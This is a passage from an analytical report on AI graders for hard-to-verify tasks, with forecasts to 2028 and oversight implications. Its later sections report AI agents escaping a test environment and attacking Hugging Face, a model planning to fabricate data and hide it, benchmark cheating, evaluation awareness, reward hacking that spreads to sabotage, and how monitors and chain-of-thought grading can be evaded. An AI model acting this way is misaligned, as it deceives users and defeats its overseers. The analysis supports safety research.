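| DeepSeek-GRM grades better with principles and voting | Method with ablations | Mixed, including soft tasks | A policy trained with the grader |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from a proof grader | Method, with results marked by mathematicians | Proofs | Soft tasks, and a policy trained without the second grader |
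| Kimi K2 improved through self-critique | Method without an ablation of self-critique | Soft and checkable | The same model trained without self-critique |
| DeepSeek-V4 improved by grading itself | Method without figures for the grader | Soft | A comparison with the old reward models |
| OpenAI has techniques for hard-to-verify tasks | Company statement | Proofs | A description of the techniques |
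| OpenAI has a universal verifier | Press reports | Unclear | Confirmation by OpenAI |

Optimists can reasonably cite adoption as evidence in favor of general-purpose graders. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which compete with each other and can run comparisons they don't publish, both chose to have their largest models grade tasks that are hard to verify. They probably wouldn't have done this if it made their models noticeably worse.

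But a developer can have other reasons for adopting model graders. DeepSeek emphasizes that its method needs few human labels, which would make it attractive even if the answers were no better than before. A developer can also stop training when quality starts to fall. So adoption is compatible with the weak version of the sceptics' view, that graders provide real but limited gains.

Meta's much smaller writing study is more informative about soft tasks than any of these reports, because the researchers compared the same model before and after training. DeepSeek and Moonshot already have the models and graders for a much larger test, so they would mainly need people to compare the answers and a second training run without the grader.

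## Forecasts for the range of trainable tasks

No developer has published a test of the same frontier model trained with and without a general-purpose grader, so estimates of how much such graders can widen the range of trainable tasks are still forecasts. Most published AI forecasts concern checkable tasks, because forecasters need a result they can agree on. They can use a benchmark score to settle a bet about mathematics, but they could read the same AI-written novel and disagree about whether it was good enough to settle a bet about fiction.

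### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters predicted 2025 benchmark results fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks related to AI research. The forecasts were almost exact for very hard mathematics (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and open-ended machine-learning problems (1.1, against 1.13). They were too high for software repairs (88%, against 80.9%) and too low for cybersecurity contests (62%, against 82%) and simple computer use (60%, against 72.6%). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue. Accuracy on benchmarks like these is little evidence that the same people could forecast progress on soft tasks.

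In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel he expected that within a year AI agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work. They did, at least where the work was easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on 1 March 2026 public models with good supporting software had an even chance of finishing software projects that would take a person between a month and several years, if the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas.

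The essay also reports that its author, though well informed, greatly underestimated how much easy checking helps. METR, a research organization, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The author had expected models to complete easily checked software projects about four times as long as the tasks they could complete in METR's tests, but the ratio turned out to be about 20. METR's tests are mostly technical too, so the gap between easily checked software and soft tasks may be even wider.

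In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a METR researcher scores ten forecasts they made in January, some of which involve soft tasks. For each of five kinds of task, the researcher named one feat they gave about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one they gave about a 20% chance. The table gives the verdicts as of 13 August.

| Kind of task | Feat given about 80% | Feat given about 20% |
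|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: proofs good enough, writing in doubt |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
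| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make a text adventure as good as an admired one: clearly not |

The researcher concludes that the milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. By early March, the same researcher had already judged the software forecasts to be much too conservative, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). But the researcher points out that the ten feats favour AI systems, because each feat had to be easy to specify.

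The forecast about a mathematics paper involves both work that a program can check and work that is harder to check. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking programs had confirmed the results. Several people still doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper.

### What developers and sceptics expect on soft tasks

Douglas also thought AI was more likely to do scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize than to succeed at a soft task such as writing a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more layers that someone can verify. Felix Rieseberg, who leads engineering on two of Anthropic's products, makes the same prediction in a podcast interview (Hoffman, *Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg*). Neither gives a date, so both could be right even if the novel came soon after the prize.

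In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that he was 90% confident of having a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan and the other half to tasks that nobody can easily verify. In the second case, models would master everything checkable, and many of those abilities would carry over to tasks that are hard to verify, but not enough of them. His forecast runs to about 2036, so it is little help in predicting 2028, and he leads a company that benefits if people believe the forecast.

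The essay from Redwood Research is more pessimistic about soft skills. Its author finds that models have poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that both improve much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. At the current rate, models seem at least several years away from matching the research taste of top human experts.

The essay also suggests that making a soft task trainable may not make models as good at it as they are at code. When work is easy to check, a model benefits during training and again in use, when it can test its own work and correct mistakes. A physician's rubric helps only during training, because the model doesn't have it when answering a real patient. The author thinks most of the advantage of checkable tasks comes from models being able to check their own work.

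Karpathy's view depends partly on what developers choose to work on. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an AI-written account of a talk that he read and published himself, gives a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula can't produce a forecast. The summary also says that many valuable fields may contain checkable structure that nobody has used yet. This fits the view that soft tasks must first be made checkable.

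*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) only implies a view on soft tasks. It describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and takes this as a sign that human-level AI isn't close. If developers have to add skills one at a time, the range of trainable tasks will widen gradually, starting with the most profitable skills.

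### Trends behind the forecasts

Agreement on single criteria has become a poor measure of progress, because the best graders in the Scale AI study already matched experts about as well as experts match one another. Plesner and colleagues had two rubric specialists review 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's marks, and neither found an error. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be about 6%. Reviewers may also accept a mark they wouldn't have given themselves, which could explain why Opus disagreed more often with experts who marked independently.

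Agreement on whole answers, without a rubric, would be a better guide to soft tasks, but nobody seems to have tracked it over time. The graders in Meta's writing study preferred machine prose, which is discouraging. The computing time needed for grading is becoming less of an obstacle, since a small Gemma model could grade a whole medical training run in about 14 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Public rubrics written by experts are scarce outside medicine. After setting aside tasks for testing, Plesner and colleagues had 3,600 medical conversations to train on, but only 269 finance tasks and 225 legal ones. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a shift from rubrics that experts write to rubrics that models generate, and then to rubrics that a model develops during its own training. The total supply is therefore growing, but the expert-written part may not be. Developers may hold many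 more expert-written rubrics in private. Douglas said in 2025 that companies were spending more on computing than on people, which suggests they could afford more expert work.

Training may not require a separate rubric for every question. Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on health questions using a fixed list of 13 general criteria, which they introduced gradually. Its HealthBench score rose by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for a model trained on rubrics specific to each question. On the part of the benchmark where several physicians had approved each criterion, the general criteria produced a gain of 25.4% and the specific rubrics 10.5%. Gunjal and colleagues had found that generic criteria worked worse than specific ones, and the gradual introduction may explain the different result. Motwani and colleagues also derived their 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics,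 so their method still relied on physicians' work and suited the test unusually well.

The most important unknown is whether human-judged gains grow with model size, because the optimists' case depends on it. Motwani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge when comparing sizes, and the choice of judge matters. On another writing benchmark, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's work beat the untrained model's 69.3% of the time with GPT-5.2 as judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2, and 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus. That 10-point spread is about half the difference between the smallest and largest models in the size comparison.

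The paper suggests that the method becomes "increasingly effective at frontier scales", but DeepSeek's V4 is more than 100 times as large as the largest model trained for the paper.

### How transfer could mislead a forecaster

Models could get better at soft tasks without graders. Amodei expects this. He thinks abilities will carry over more widely as developers add more kinds of task to reinforcement learning, and he compares this with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a small collection of fiction and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalized much better.

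Others see less transfer. A Redwood Research author thinks taste comes mostly from learning to predict text or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. According to programmerraja, in *AI insights*, Karpathy says leading models still tell the same joke about scientists not trusting atoms that they told three or four years ago, despite huge gains in coding. Karpathy blames this on developers not rewarding humour in training. One joke is weak evidence, since a model may give its most probable joke even when it could write a better one.

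When a model trained with a model grader writes better essays than its predecessor, some of the improvement may come from training on checkable tasks. Suppose that in 2028 people prefer such a model's essays to its predecessor's 70% of the time, but would also have preferred the essays of a copy trained only on checkable tasks to the predecessor's 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they would then choose the grader-trained model's essays over the copy's about 61% of the time, so the grader would account for only about half of the improvement.

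Without such a copy, a forecaster could compare fields where the developer used a grader with fields where it didn't. Transfer should help in both, so extra improvement in the graded fields would suggest that the grader caused it. This evidence would be imperfect, because skills learned from a grader in one field could also carry over to others, and developers rarely disclose which fields they graded. A larger base model could produce the same broad improvement as transfer.

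### Three outcomes to the end of 2028

Forecasters need a fixed list of tasks and a fixed test to tell the outcomes apart. The list here has five checklist tasks, where experts can write down most of what matters and a grader can look up the facts: medical advice, legal memos, financial analysis, research reports with citations, and lesson plans. It also has five judgement tasks, where quality depends more on taste or on results that are known only later: short fiction, essays, humour, research plans and business strategy.

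A task passes if qualified judges, who don't know which model wrote which answer, prefer the grader-trained model in at least 60% of comparisons with a copy that got the same amount of extra training on checkable tasks. The advantage must also last through a run of at least a million graded answers, about the length of the medical runs in the Scale AI study, though developers may repair the grader and the rubrics during the run. If nobody runs this exact test, the closest published comparisons would have to substitute for it.

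- **Broad widening:** at least three checklist tasks and at least three judgement tasks pass.
- **Uneven widening:** at least three tasks pass in one group but not in the other. The checklist group is the likelier one, although the best human evidence so far is for short fiction.
- **Stall:** fewer than three tasks pass in either group, because gains level off near the reliability of present graders.

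The probabilities below are this reference's judgement and rest on three estimates. There is about an 80% chance that most checklist tasks pass. Developers can already write rubrics from searches, attack them before training and rewrite them during it, and capable graders are cheap. The estimate isn't higher because nobody has yet shown that doctors prefer a model's answers after rubric training, and in one major study rubrics made answers longer and less accurate.

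If most checklist tasks pass, there is about a 30% chance that most judgement tasks pass too. Annotators clearly preferred the trained model's short stories, but that model was small and had plenty of room to improve. Graders' taste in prose is also doubtful, and it may take years to learn whether a research plan or business strategy worked. If the checklist tasks fail, the chance that most judgement tasks pass drops to about 25%, since the same weaknesses in graders would probably affect both.

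Multiplying these estimates gives 24% for broad widening, 61% for uneven widening and 15% for a stall. The table rounds these figures and lists one result to look for in each case.

| Outcome | Probability | Result that would point to it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad widening | 25% | Human readers prefer grader-trained fiction or essays to those of the control copy at three model sizes, by the widest margin at the largest, which has at least 100 billion parameters | End of 2027 |
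| Uneven widening | 60% | Doctors prefer grader-trained medical answers to the control copy's at least 60% of the time, while the same method scores below 55% with experts on research plans | June 2028 |
| Stall | 15% | In two fields, experts see no improvement between the first tenth of a million-answer run and its end, despite a frontier grader and repeated repairs | End of 2027 |

The best argument for a higher chance of broad widening, perhaps 45%, is that progress on soft tasks may be hard to see until it is nearly complete. For example, *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, tested whether 12 models could reproduce an experiment in which two players argue about a handwritten digit in front of a judge that sees only a few pixels. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when graded as pass or fail, but models had been improving since GPT-3.5 when graded on a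 list of 14 requirements.

The early attempts were so poor that a checker would have found almost no difference between them. A forecaster in 2023 might have concluded that reinforcement learning could never work on the task. Models may likewise be getting better at research ideas or fiction while their work is still too poor to use. However, this was a single coding task, and its author could list what a correct solution needed. This example is better evidence about checklist tasks than about judgement tasks, so it raises the 80% estimate more than the 30% one.

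A 30% chance of a stall is also a reasonable estimate. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a small policy learned to fool a grader many times its size, and some evidence suggests that graders miss more errors as policies improve. Transfer also makes the test harder to pass, because the control copy keeps improving too. A grader might add almost nothing to a model that already writes well, even if it would add a lot to one that writes badly. The 15% figure assumes that developers can keep finding criteria on which even a strong model falls short, which is more plausible for legal memos than for jokes.

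## Consequences for uneven abilities and for the supervision of AI

Models that can complete a month's worth of easily checked programming still tell stale jokes. This is an example of what researchers call jaggedness, which is uneven ability across tasks that people find similarly hard. Two of the three outcomes in the forecast could make jaggedness worse, even if models improved at everything.

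As an invented example, suppose a model scores 80 on checkable tasks, 60 on checklist tasks such as legal memos, and 50 on judgement tasks such as short fiction, where 100 is the work of a top expert. Suppose also that by the end of 2028, further training adds 15 points on checkable tasks and, through transfer, 5 points on each of the other two kinds. Where model graders work, they add another 20 points.

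| Outcome | Checkable | Checklist | Judgement | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Broad widening | 95 | 85 | 75 | 20 |
| Uneven widening | 95 | 85 | 55 | 40 |
| Stall | 95 | 65 | 55 | 40 |

Uneven widening and a stall produce the same overall gap, but the steepest drop in ability is in a different place. After a stall, it remains between checkable tasks and everything else, and a company can plan around it by giving the model coding work and leaving memos to people. After uneven widening, it lies between checklist tasks and judgement tasks, which are often parts of the same job. A model might collect every figure a financial analyst needs and then recommend a poor strategy, and the analyst would have little warning of where the model's competence ended.

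Even if graders made many more tasks trainable, AI abilities might not become more even. If graders added 10 points instead of 20, the gap would stay at 30. Checkable tasks would also keep an advantage in use, because a model can test its own work on them.

### Unevenness within one answer

Rubric training can also make a single answer more uneven by improving the qualities a rubric lists while others decline. In the Scale AI study, a panel rated five specific qualities of medical answers from 1 to 7. Completeness was rated lowest before training and highest afterwards, while conciseness ended up lowest. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings grew from 1.35 points to 2.83.

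A 5 for safety may not mean the same as a 5 for relevance, so the exact distance between the scores matters less than the change in their order. People often judge qualities they can't see by ones they can. A doctor who covers every relevant point usually knows the subject, so a patient can reasonably treat thoroughness as a sign of accuracy. A patient who did so with the trained model would have trusted it more as it became less accurate.

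### Comparing gains on soft and checkable benchmarks

Judging by published scores, progress on soft tasks seems to be keeping up with progress on math. Training with RubricHub raised a model's HealthBench score by 46.5 points, not far short of the 62 points that DeepSeek's first reasoning model gained on the AIME, a math exam.

But these points measure problems solved on the AIME, whereas on HealthBench they measure credit under a rubric, which can rise without better answers, as in the Scale AI study. Gunjal and colleagues found a larger benefit from rubrics in medicine than in science, which could be because rubrics help more in medicine or because HealthBench scores are easier to inflate.

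OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers professional work of the sort that developers often grade with rubrics, but its main score comes from human experts' judgments. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work such as legal documents, slide decks and spreadsheets. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts in each occupation compared models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better. OpenAI's successive models improved roughly linearly.

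GDPval's win rate against human work is better evidence about soft tasks than a rubric score, but it is hard to compare with a share of problems solved. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ignoring ties, raising the win rate from 48% to 60% against the same human work takes an improvement of about 0.5 on the formula's quality scale, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes about 0.75. Progress on GDPval could therefore seem to slow even if the work kept improving at the same rate.

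Some gains also have little to do with professional skill. A general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and page layouts, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 points. The experts particularly liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A single win rate combines these strengths, so two models with the same score could have opposite strengths and weaknesses.

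GDPval also doesn't test whether models can work out what needs doing, which is a hard part of many jobs. Its tasks come with full instructions, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. Most benchmarks with exact answer checks have this limitation too, so both kinds of benchmark probably overstate how well models would handle a vague request from a manager.

A fairer comparison would use programming and legal tasks that each take an expert about seven hours, the average for GDPval. The same models would attempt both, and experts would compare the results with human work in the same way. Tests of the code could show how closely the experts' preferences followed correctness. If legal work improved as fast as programming by that measure, that would be much stronger evidence that model graders were making abilities more even.

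### Graders as tools for oversight

GDPval also provides evidence about how well people can supervise AI. Experts took seven hours on average to do a task but a little over an hour to compare finished versions of it, so judging was much quicker than doing, as the optimists' first premise requires. But their judgments weren't very consistent, and they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts.

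They also estimate how much time an expert could save by trying a model first and redoing any unsatisfactory work. In a simple version of that calculation, an expert takes seven hours to do a task and one hour to review the model's attempt, and 47.6% of attempts are good enough. The average time per task then falls to 4.7 hours.

If the reviewer wrongly accepts half of the unsatisfactory attempts, the average falls further, to 2.8 hours, but about a quarter of the finished work is worse than what the expert would have produced alone. A manager who looked only at hours would conclude that the careless reviewer was more productive.

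A good model grader could reduce such errors by listing specific faults and where they occur. The reviewer could check each one in a few minutes without trusting the grader's overall verdict. DeepSeek's proof grader worked much like this. The tools developers build to train AI on soft tasks could therefore help people supervise work they couldn't check unaided. But the list won't help with faults the grader misses, and a reviewer who sees a short list may become less careful.

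OpenAI already uses models to supervise other models' behaviour. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system with one layer that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and other agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

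OpenAI tested the system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is promising, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it strengthened the system. A problem in September was a better test because it was new. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

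Outside evaluators found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

Serious problems are rare, so even an accurate monitor can overwhelm its human reviewers with false alerts. Suppose 100 of a million sessions contain a serious problem, and a monitor catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It produces 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If reviewers saw only the sessions that a second, equally accurate monitor also flagged, and the two made independent mistakes, there would be about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones, which people could handle. But if both monitors misread the same harmless sessions, most of the 10,000 false alerts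 would remain. Kohli's panel of nine graders was worth only about two independent votes, so adding monitors may help much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

A monitor still has an important advantage over a training grader because the policy gets no reward for satisfying it. The same model could therefore work well as a monitor and badly as a source of rewards. The advantage shrinks if developers keep adjusting the training until the alerts stop, because they are selecting for models that don't trigger the monitor.

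### When training and measurement fail together

The pessimistic argument about supervision begins with a grader whose mistakes favour convincing answers. Training with this grader makes such answers more common, so the model's score also rises on a benchmark that uses a similar grader. Human reviewers may also approve, since Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on human approval. The training reward, benchmark score and human reviews would then all look encouraging, but the same fault could explain all three.

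An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows what such an answer might look like. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. A rubric that checked only for the required figures would give the invented ones full marks. OpenAI said its reports described individual cases and did not indicate how often such things happen. The reports also don't establish that a faulty grader caused this incident.

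The evidence is clearer that cheating can ruin a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow.

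| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Software tasks are among the easiest to score automatically, but they still have some of the problems of soft tasks, because deciding whether a success was legitimate requires judging how the model did the work. Here, that judgement changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24. The figure of 11.3 hours could still be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would have counted as success.

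METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That approach was sensible, but it works only while enough other measurements remain reliable. A developer training a model on legal memos or business plans would have fewer reliable measurements to use.

The episode doesn't fully support the pessimistic argument, which requires the failure to go unnoticed. METR noticed the cheating and published its effect on the estimate. The model's faults were fairly obvious, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But METR added that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

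Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that behaves well only when there are signs of a test would score well, but users might not see the same behaviour. A better grader wouldn't fix this, because the grader could already be marking every test answer correctly.

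### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Besides lowering the quality of answers, reward hacking may lead to wider misbehaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in training could also start to deceive people and sabotage work. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its reward and then trained it on real programming environments. The model developed the wider misbehaviour even though the researchers had not trained it to deceive or sabotage.

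Strict instructions not to cheat made the problem worse. One likely reason is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban also learns to defy its developers. In inoculation prompting, the mitigation that worked, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting. Cheating there no longer involves disobedience, so the model is less likely to learn to defy its developers.

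Anthropic describes the limits of inoculation prompting in a separate post. Developers may find it hard to tell beforehand which prompts will work, and in some cases repeated training on the same data weakened the effect. This weakening is a concern for soft tasks, where long training also exposes a grader's flaws. Inoculation prompting also does not repair the reward, although the post cites an experiment in which Azarbal and colleagues reduced reward hacking itself by using such prompts during reinforcement learning.

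It isn't clear how far Anthropic's result applies to rubric training. Exploiting a programming test is a distinct act that a model could connect with other kinds of dishonesty. The weak medical grader mostly gave undeserved credit for partial or implied answers, and a model could gradually learn to give such answers without anything resembling a decision to cheat. If so, rewarding invented evidence would carry a greater risk of wider misbehaviour than rewarding padding, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

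Good behaviour may spread in the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks covering honesty, reward hacking, health advice and related areas. Training on health data alone also improved results on reward hacking and deception.

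Many of those benchmarks probably overlap, and the count doesn't measure the size of the improvements. The result is still useful evidence for the optimists, because health advice is a soft task and the benefits extended beyond it. Together with Anthropic's study, it suggests that the behaviour a grader actually rewards can affect how a model behaves on other tasks, for better or worse. Developers therefore have more reason to look for a grader's flaws, which could affect more than the answers it grades.

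The link to real incidents is less certain. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint inquiry by METR and Redwood Research staff, concluded that the main motive for the Hugging Face attack seemed to be learning how a test's automated scorer worked. That fits the idea that training can make models preoccupied with their graders, but it doesn't establish where the preoccupation came from. METR has asked companies to investigate how training and deployment conditions produce such motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

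### Keeping a model's reasoning away from graders

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Supervisors can read it for signs of misbehaviour that the answer doesn't reveal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor if it writes this in its reasoning.

OpenAI's guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. METR had already credited OpenAI in June with not training against the chain of thought. The guidelines also call for graders that penalize attempts to exploit the training environment.

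Combining those two rules takes care. Suppose four answers all exploit the same flaw, and only one admits it in the reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning gives that one 0 and the others 1. Under GRPO, the answer that admits the exploit gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three get 0.58 each. Training then discourages admitting the exploit and reinforces using it. A grader that sees only actions and answers may miss the exploit, but it gives the model no direct incentive to leave it out of the reasoning.

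*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that ungraded reasoning is useful evidence because it may contain information, such as an intention to misbehave, that the model is rewarded for keeping out of its outputs. Once the reward also depends on the reasoning, the absence of such an intention from the reasoning could mean either that the model doesn't have one or that it has learned to omit it.

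Under this rule the grader can't see the model's reasoning, so it may be unable to tell a sound diagnosis from a lucky guess. Developers can recover some of this information by asking the model to justify its answer and grading the justification. DeepSeek did this with proofs when it rewarded the model being trained for accurately assessing its own work. Grading the justification makes it less trustworthy as evidence, but the grader still doesn't see the private reasoning.

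Companies have had trouble following the rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the reasoning in part of the training of several released models, including 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. An earlier Redwood essay, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, so even well-informed outsiders couldn't tell that OpenAI had it too.

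OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little harm. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability (how well a monitor can predict their behaviour) stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agrees and considers this evidence moderately strong. Its reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training taught the models to stop mentioning something worrying, such as a desire for power.

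The evidence can't rule this out because frontier training is so large. If a model mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the grader would penalize about 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Comparing the graders' scores with and without the reasoning might not detect such a small effect, but over a very long run it could still teach the model not to mention that one subject.

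Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it either. The reviewer notes that training on answers alone can also change how a model reasons. New models also sometimes learn from the outputs of older ones, so a damaged chain of thought in one model could affect its successors. The reviewer thinks either effect could matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading did.

Some evidence is encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models didn't appear to reduce monitorability much, and that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to supervise, although it uses more computing power. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and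 that’s good* reports that models have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning.

OpenAI doesn't assume this will last. It has since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report, the test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Such a test would need to detect rare omissions as well as general changes. Redwood's reviewer worries that a model could stop mentioning the goals supervisors most need to know about while its monitorability score stayed the same.
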